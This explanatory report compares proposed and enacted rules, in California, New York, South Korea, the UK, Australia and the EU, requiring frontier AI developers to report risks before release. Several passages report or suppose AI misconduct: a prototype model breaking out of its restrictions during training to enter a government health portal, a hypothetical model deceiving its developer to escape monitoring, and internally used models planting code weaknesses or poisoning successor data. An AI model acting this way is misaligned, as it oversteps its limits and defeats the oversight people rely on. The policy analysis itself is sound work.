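# Whether a national government should require frontier AI developers to report risks before release, and what it can do without a law

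## What a pre-release risk report is and when it could be required

A pre-release risk report is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the severe harm the model could do, the steps the developer has taken to prevent it, and the risk that remains. The developer publishes it or hands it to a government at or before the model's release. Some governments require these reports by law, while others rely on companies to write them voluntarily. In December 2026, several of the governments without a requirement are deciding whether voluntary reporting is enough.

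The duty, where it exists, falls on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training one takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Google's American parent. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so nobody can reverse the release. Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France and Naver in South Korea also build large models, but American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading ones, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A government outside those two countries that wants these reports is therefore asking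 mostly foreign companies for them.

California defines severe harm in a 2025 law, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The European Union's list is similar but adds harmful manipulation, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI.

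### What the report contains

Suppose a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer first tests for this capability with standard sets of questions and with red teams, groups that act as attackers and try to draw out more than the standard questions would. The report gives the results and then describes the safeguards: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and security against theft of the model's parameters. The developer then has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more an argument than a measurement. The report ends with the decision to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI told MPs it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough".

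The amount of this information that a government receives varies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version, which the EU calls a Model Report. It covers the safeguards and their known limits, the developer's justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and the developer's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The developer must include any findings from outside evaluators, or justify not using an outside evaluator. California requires only summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside involvement and the other steps the developer took. A system card, the public document on tests and safeguards that developers commonly issue with a new model, is enough if it contains these summaries.

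The passage on remaining risk is the hardest to judge from outside, because for now each company assesses its own model against a standard it chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Unlike the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers also seldom state their risk limits as explicit numbers.

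That standard is set in a separate document, the safety framework, which covers all of a developer's models and sets out in advance what the developer will do if one of them reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At "Critical", it requires a halt to further development until specified protections are in place. The risk report applies the framework's rules to one model.

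An incident report differs from both because it covers something that has already happened, and the model involved need not be on sale. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. A duty to report risks before release would not have made OpenAI tell the government any sooner, because the prototype was still in training.

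### The choices inside a reporting duty

Legislators have to decide which companies must report, and they can base the requirement on computing power, revenue or a model's capabilities. California uses the first two. Its law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add risk summaries. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a very dangerous model without having to publish a summary of its risks. Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but nobody knows whether a model meets a capability threshold until someone has tested it, whereas a developer can estimate computing power before training starts. California's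 law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

The existing rules do not strictly require a report before release. California requires it before deployment "or concurrently with" it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the EU deadline as prior to release, but the code itself requires developers to provide the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may take up to 15 business days more if they send an interim version and the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, considers them to be acting in good faith. Neither rule guarantees officials any time to read the full report before the public can use the model.

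A developer can publish its report or send it only to a few officials. Publishing lets researchers and rival companies check the report, but it may also expose trade secrets or show attackers where the safeguards are weak. California requires developers to publish their reports but allows redactions if they explain them. Under the EU code, developers give the AI Office a report with nothing redacted except what national security law protects, and they publish a summary where the risks call for one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar split for models that companies use internally, with high-level summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

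Existing rules and proposals also differ on who checks a developer's work. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders took part, but doesn't require them to involve any. A draft bill in the US Congress would have gone further by having licensed auditors inspect large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An Australian parliamentary committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release. It does so by agreement, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explains, and has no power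 to require developers to take part.

The last choice is what happens after a bad report. Fines can penalize a report that is late, incomplete or false, and the American draft set them at up to $1 million per violation per day. A report may also be honest but alarming. Under a disclosure-only law such as California's, no official can block a release because of such a report, although a large developer is legally required to comply with its own published framework. The Commons committee wants a regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

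### One model's timeline

A hypothetical model, Larch, illustrates the timing. Its developer is an American company with revenue well above $500 million. Training uses 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes Larch a frontier model under California's definition. Customers use it through an online service rather than downloading it. Training ends on 1 March 2027, and on 15 March the company's researchers start using Larch to write code and run experiments. Outside evaluators test it from 3 to 28 May, and the company releases it to the public on 21 June.

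| Date in 2027 | Event | What could fall due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training ends | A notice that the model exists, with the computing power used and the capabilities the developer expects |
| 15 March | Internal deployment begins | A report on the risks of use inside the company |
| 3–28 May | Outside testing | The evaluators' findings, sent to government directly or through the developer |
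| 7 June | Two weeks before release | The EU deadline for confirming the safety framework; a possible deadline for a full risk report |
| Mid-June at the latest | Three months of internal use | A confidential summary of internal-use risks, on California's default schedule |
| 21 June | Public release | California's transparency report; the EU's Model Report |
| 12 July | 15 business days after release | The full EU report, if the AI Office accepted a delay |
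| 21 December | Six months after release | An updated EU report, if Larch has changed and is still among the developer's most capable models |

Fourteen weeks pass between the first internal use and the release. During that time, the model can have access inside the company that no customer has. Charnock and colleagues note that such a model, if misaligned or compromised, could plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. Internal use can also be widespread before development ends, and they quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A rule tied only to release would leave Larch's 14 weeks unreported, and if the developer abandoned the model in June, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it would never have to report.

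A report due on 15 March, however, would be mostly forecast, because the outside evaluators would not have started and some of the safeguards might not exist yet. By 7 June the test results would be in, but a regulator would have ten working days to read them, ask questions and decide. A government could ask for a short report in March and a full one in June, but this would mean more work for both the developer and the regulator.

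Incident reports have separate deadlines. If Larch broke out of a test and into another company's network on 10 May, and the developer noticed that day, the EU code would require a first report by 15 May, provided the breach was serious. The code allows two days if a model has disrupted critical infrastructure, and ten after a death. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines incidents narrowly. A break-in that hurt nobody and did limited damage would probably count only if Larch had deceived its developer to get past the controls, in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely.

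### Statute, regulation, code and commitment

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees, and only the legislature can change it. That is a drawback for a threshold like 10^26, which may describe the frontier one year and not the next. Legislatures therefore often let a minister or agency fill in details through regulations, which are also binding but can be revised faster. Under the California statute, for example, the state's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations naming federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows those federal rules then also meets the state's incident-reporting requirements.

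A code of practice sets out in detail how to meet a duty. The EU's code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site by the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show compliance some other way. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

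A voluntary commitment is a promise that no statute enforces. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and AISI's testing also depends on voluntary commitments. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation or lose goodwill, but it pays no fine. Law can make such commitments enforceable. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, although each company still writes its own terms.

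### Where governments stand in December 2026

UK ministers rely on voluntary testing and are seeking an international agreement at the G20 summit of November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, while the Commons committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Australia announced on 10 November that it will legislate, but it has published no draft, thresholds or start date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The United States has no federal one, since the sponsor of the main bill was still reworking it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act imposes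 binding duties, and following the code is one way to meet them. South Korea's framework act sets requirements for "high-impact" AI systems in critical sectors, according to Bengio and colleagues.

People who disagree about what a government should do next disagree partly about factual questions, such as whether developers report more fully when the law obliges them to, how much a report can miss if it is finished before the public has used the model, and whether a regulator could understand the reports and act on them in time. The UK Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it forces developers to accept independent testing. Evidence can help show whether companies would really withhold their models, and whether one report could satisfy several countries or each new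 law would require another.

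## The case for a law that requires reports and nothing more

A disclosure-only law penalizes frontier developers that fail to report or report falsely, but leaves release decisions to them. The argument for requiring only reports is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards for frontier models, but a legislature can require honest reports now and learn from them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of this reasoning. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. The report endorses no particular law. It argues that developers know their own models best, so a government should draw on their knowledge while making sure that others can check it, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Developers were disclosing little at the time. In the 2024 Foundation Model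 Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public, the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about their measures against those risks.

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry to illustrate the danger of leaving such information with companies. Cigarette makers stressed uncertainty in public even though their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. The first American regulation, in 1966, required one line of warning on each packet. In 1998 the four largest companies settled lawsuits with state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Earlier disclosure could have helped smokers and spared the companies some of that litigation. The report doesn't suggest that AI companies have the same motives. It also notes that a smoker who reads a warning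 can quit, but nobody can opt out of the effects of widely used AI on society. Reports on frontier models therefore have to work mainly through people who can act on them, such as officials, journalists, researchers and business customers.

The reports also give the government evidence. Legislators who act early on thin evidence may impose useless rules, and those who wait may act after the harm has happened. A reporting duty addresses this uncertainty with a fairly small burden on companies. If the risks turn out to be small, companies have lost some staff time, and if the risks are large, the government has a record on which to base stricter rules. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

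A legal requirement also protects careful developers from being undercut. Suppose one company spends weeks testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and publishes the worrying results, while a rival releases a similar model and publishes nothing. The first company has lost time and attracted bad headlines, so it may publish less next time. Anthropic made this argument in a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Without a law, it wrote, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since by its own account the bill would turn practices it already followed into obligations for its competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does suggest that the minimum standard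 that all developers meet is low.

Supporters can also defend leaving the release decision with the developer. To block a model, a regulator needs a standard that the model has failed, and Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". A law that set a test today might set a poor one, and companies would then train their models to pass it. Under a disclosure-only law, the developer chooses the tests and remains responsible for the decision, but it may not keep its reasoning private or lie about it.

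### California's SB 53

California took this approach in SB 53, whose thresholds and definitions of harm the previous section described. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states.

The central document is the safety framework. According to the text on AGORA, it must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can weaken its promises, but if it makes a material change,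 it must publish the new version and explain the reasons within 30 days.

Developers publish the transparency report on each model on their own websites, and no agency has to receive or approve it. A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require one.

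Every three months, a large developer separately and confidentially sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers' internal assessments public, according to the California Assembly committee, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns.

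Developers send incident reports to the same office, but the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. Each year from January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of who must comply. These reports turn disclosures into evidence for later rules, although legislators won't be able to tell from the office's report which company had which problem.

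SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban covers more than the required documents. If an executive tells journalists that a model passed safety tests that the company never ran, the statement could break the law.

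However, somebody has to know that a statement is false, and without a compulsory auditor that person will often be an employee. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Legislators removed contractors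 from these protections, which leaves a gap because companies often hire outsiders to test their models.

The attorney general can go to court to seek up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the company's own framework. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for these penalties, that is at most 0.2% of revenue per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that $1 million was too much for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

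### What Larch's developer would file

Larch, the invented model from the previous section, went into internal use on 15 March 2027 and was released publicly on 21 June. Its developer counts as large under SB 53, so every part of the law applies.

| When | What the developer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| At all times | A current safety framework, with any material change published and explained within 30 days | The public, on the company's website |
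| By 15 June, then every three months | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| On or before 21 June | A transparency report with basic facts about Larch, summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside testing | The public, on the company's website |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | The Office of Emergency Services |
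| Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A disclosure of the incident | The police or another suitable authority |

Several events in Larch's history require no filing. The developer doesn't have to tell anyone that the model exists when training ends on 1 March, or give notice when it starts using Larch internally two weeks later. It also doesn't have to publish the report by the outside evaluators who test the model in May.

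The confidential summary due in June is the only document about Larch's risks that a state official is certain to receive before the release, and even this depends on the developer's choices. If the company had told the office that it would report every six months, and that schedule counted as reasonable, the first summary covering Larch could arrive in September, almost three months after the release. The duty also covers "any assessment" of internal risk but doesn't say when the company must make one. The company has to assess Larch at a particular point only if its own framework promises that it will.

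### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite based on California's law. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

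The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same kind of transparency report. It differs in how closely the state supervises the companies. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Suppose Larch's developer discovers on 10 May that the model has been deceiving it to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report this to New York by 13 May and to California by 25 May.

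To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also register by filing a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a license, but a developer can't fail on safety grounds because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For violations of the main reporting duties, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

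A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the system. Unlike any California agency, it can write rules, including ones that add to what developers must report or publish. Developers also need its approval to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, so Larch's developer couldn't choose September by itself. But the amended act has no whistleblower section.

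New York is also spending more on supervision. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help the office review the companies' frameworks. In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state can therefore read the reports closely, ask for more and sue over false ones, but a developer whose report is truthful and alarming may still release the model.

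### South Korea's version

California and New York have state laws, and a December 2025 presidential order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). South Korea has a national law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for high-impact systems, generative AI and what it calls high-performance AI, which covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, almost exactly the American threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of high-performance systems may have to set up a risk management plan and user protection measures for the whole life of the system, and report on them.

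South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign companies. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, advises American firms to check before launch whether they comply. The fines are small, and for now the government isn't imposing them. Park (2026) reports a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000), and *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the government promised a grace period of at least a year for both fines and fact-finding investigations.

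The duties still apply during the grace period. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that companies asked for the duties to be suspended too, and that the science ministry refused. Critics think this makes little difference. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A grace period lets companies and officials learn the system before anyone is fined for a mistake, which fits the case for starting with disclosure. But it also means that the Korean act can't yet provide evidence on whether developers write better reports when a national government can fine them.

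The Korean act also goes beyond disclosure. Its enforcement decree refers to suspension and corrective orders from the ministry, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. A government that wanted only reports would have to leave out such powers if it copied the act.

### Can a government compel these statements?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. Legal commentators have said the RAISE Act could be challenged on this ground, and SB 53 is open to the same challenge. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to require only the kinds of disclosure that American courts have tended to accept. A requirement is more likely to survive a challenge if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" rather than "highly subjective", and if providing it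 isn't unduly burdensome.

Much of what SB 53 requires meets this description. Larch's release date, its languages and the date of an incident are all plain facts. The risk summaries fit less clearly, because whether a model creates a material risk of killing more than 50 people is a disputed prediction, and a developer that considers such fears exaggerated could object to having to write about them.

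Supporters can reply that the law doesn't require the company to express any particular view. The company summarizes its own assessments, carried out under a framework it wrote, and is free to conclude that the risk is negligible. The summary is a factual account of what the company did and found. The burden is also modest for a company that already publishes system cards, since the system card can serve as the report. This reply is good but incomplete, because the state still chose the subject and defined catastrophic risk, and a judge might see that as forcing companies into a public controversy. If a court struck down the requirement for risk summaries, a clause in SB 53 would keep the rest of the law in force, including the incident reports and the whistleblower rules.

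An American law would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment if it asked developers to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, as the EU code does, because that explanation is closer to an opinion. The legally safest American law would therefore ask for the least judgment, even though the developer's judgment about the remaining risk is what outside readers most need to see. Governments in other countries aren't bound by the First Amendment and could ask for the fuller account.

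### Reports that comply and say little

The California Assembly committee told legislators that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. A developer could probably comply by promising to consider appropriate safeguards if its experts become concerned, though readers would learn little from that. They would learn more from a promise to hold back any model that helps untrained people complete more than a stated share of the steps in making a pathogen.

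The penalties may even encourage vague promises. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so each precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. Critics of disclosure policies call the result "transparency washing", meaning that companies publish documents and governments collect them while nothing else changes.

Bommasani and colleagues reply that reports should be public and that a government should plan in advance how it will use them. When reports are public, journalists, researchers and customers can compare a thin one with a rival's fuller one and ask why the company left things out. If the comparison affects sales or reputation, developers have a reason to compete on safety, which Bommasani and colleagues call a "race to the top". But they expect this race when outsiders verify the disclosures as well as read them. Customers who can't tell a thorough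 test from a superficial one may well prefer the company with the more reassuring report.

A legislature can also make it harder for developers to file empty reports without giving anyone power over releases. New York has done so by requiring detail and letting its regulator ask for more. If most companies filed vague frameworks in 2027, New York's regulator could issue a rule requiring particular information, whereas California would need a new statute. A government could go further and require every developer to report the same tests in the same format. The law would still require only disclosure, but officials would have to choose the tests, and a reason to leave that choice to developers is that testing is immature.

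These replies work better against dishonesty than against vagueness. The law bans false statements, so a company can't legally invent a test result, and the whistleblower rules make it more likely that someone would report it for doing so. But a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" isn't false, and an employee who thinks it inadequate has no violation to report unless the danger is specific and substantial. Finding out whether companies have written fuller reports since the law took effect would require examining the reports themselves.

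The California report calls transparency "often insufficient" without ways to verify what companies disclose, and it recommends assessments by third parties who have no commercial ties to the developer. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The report also recommends a safe harbor for independent researchers, meaning legal protection for people who test a company's models in good faith. Developers' terms of service often forbid such testing and allow the company to ban or sue those who do it. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for this protection in an open letter in March 2024. SB 53 doesn't provide it, so an outsider may need the developer's permission to check Larch's transparency report after the release.

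## The case for linking reports to independent checks and a power to stop release

Under California's and New York's laws, the developer of a frontier model chooses the safety standard, tests the model against it, writes the report and decides whether to release the model. People who want stronger laws object that the company is judging itself. They want someone outside the company to check the report, and a public authority to have the power to stop the release if the check finds problems.

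The objection applies to honest companies too. A developer keeps the revenue from an early release, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. This gives the developer a reason to settle doubtful cases in favor of releasing, and competition strengthens that reason. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Axios reporting reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

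Suppose the outside evaluators who test Larch in May conclude that it would help an untrained person make a pathogen, but its developer believes its filters will prevent this. California officials who agree with the evaluators could warn hospitals and the public, which would help somewhat, but they couldn't delay the release on 21 June. A regulator with power over the release could hold Larch back until someone had tested the filters properly, or limit it to customers with a legitimate need.

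Developers sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But without a legal power to stop release, the public depends on every company making that choice every time, including companies that are short of money or behind their rivals.

A government could also require outside checks without taking a power to stop release. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). American developers accepted outside auditing in principle in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. An audit makes it harder for a company to deceive the public, but an auditor who finds a serious danger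 may be unable to stop the company from releasing the model. A regulator that could stop a release but had no outside checks would have little besides the developer's own report on which to base an order. Most of the proposals below therefore combine the two.

### What two British committees want

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry in October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about that evidence, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies said they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law notes that they apply different safety thresholds.

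The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. The government has no legal power to obtain access to models. Developers are not required to have their safety claims independently verified, produce safety evidence before release, or report incidents. No authority can halt a deployment, and controls on training and internal use are weak. The remaining gaps concern irreversible model releases, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

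The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI had tested Larch and agreed with the worried evaluators, it could only have tried to persuade the developer.

The committee proposes a compulsory safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before a developer deploys a high-risk system. The developer would have to support its claims with evidence and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This would stop a developer from getting a modest version of a model through the assessment and adding dangerous features afterward.

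A new regulator would have the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers may be more willing to show AISI their unfinished work if AISI can't punish them for it. But that advantage would shrink if they expected AISI to pass everything it learned to the regulator.

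A British regulator would also have limited reach, since most frontier developers are abroad. It could forbid the sale of Larch in Britain, but it couldn't easily make a company in California stop training it. It would have even less control over an open-weight model, which British users could download from a foreign website. The committee doesn't treat a domestic regulator as sufficient, and also wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

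Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar recommendation two months earlier, though its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners or flag workers for discipline without good cause. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. It also considers prior approval for high-risk activities.

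The human rights committee objects that large developers can pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users are often less able to find or prevent problems. Its 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026).

The two committees would give a regulator different jobs. Larch might not help anyone make a weapon but still discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications. Testing the model before release could address the first concern, but the second depends on the employer's data and decisions, so a regulator would have to examine how the employer uses the model. A bill meant to satisfy both committees would need to specify which decisions require approval. Otherwise, the regulator could have to review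 thousands of ordinary products alongside a few frontier models.

### What Australia has announced

Australia's government wants both independent evaluation and a regulator, but it hasn't said whether the regulator could stop a release. It announced the plan after an OpenAI model broke into a government health portal. According to Piper Alderman, frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia would have six duties:

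- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The Commons committee proposes a similar division of work.

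The government hasn't settled most of the details that would decide how strict the law is. It hasn't defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident, and it hasn't said what evaluators may see or how the law would protect trade secrets. It also hasn't set the penalties or decided whether directors could be personally liable. The requirement to "allow" evaluation could mean anything from answering an evaluator's questions to giving evaluators access to the company's systems for months.

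It is also unclear whether a company's admissions could be used against it. An Australian parliamentary committee had recommended limits on the use of information that companies disclose voluntarily, to encourage them to report problems early. The announcement doesn't mention such limits, although the government has separately agreed to explore them for incident reports.

### How the EU's rules work

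The EU already combines reports with a power to withdraw a model. Larch shows how the process works for a model sold in Europe.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely enough to affect the whole EU, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Larch uses 2 × 10^26, so it would cross the EU threshold after about 5% of its training. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a company planning a run of this size would have to give notice early. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities.

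A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must next confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, the developer defines levels of risk and states which it will accept.

The developer then tests Larch, assesses the risks and applies safeguards. Under the code, it may continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also needs outside evaluators, unless it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or Larch is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. The developer records all this in its Model Report.

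Up to this point, the developer is still assessing its own model. The EU differs from California in what officials can do with the result. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

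The act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larch's developer earned $10 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

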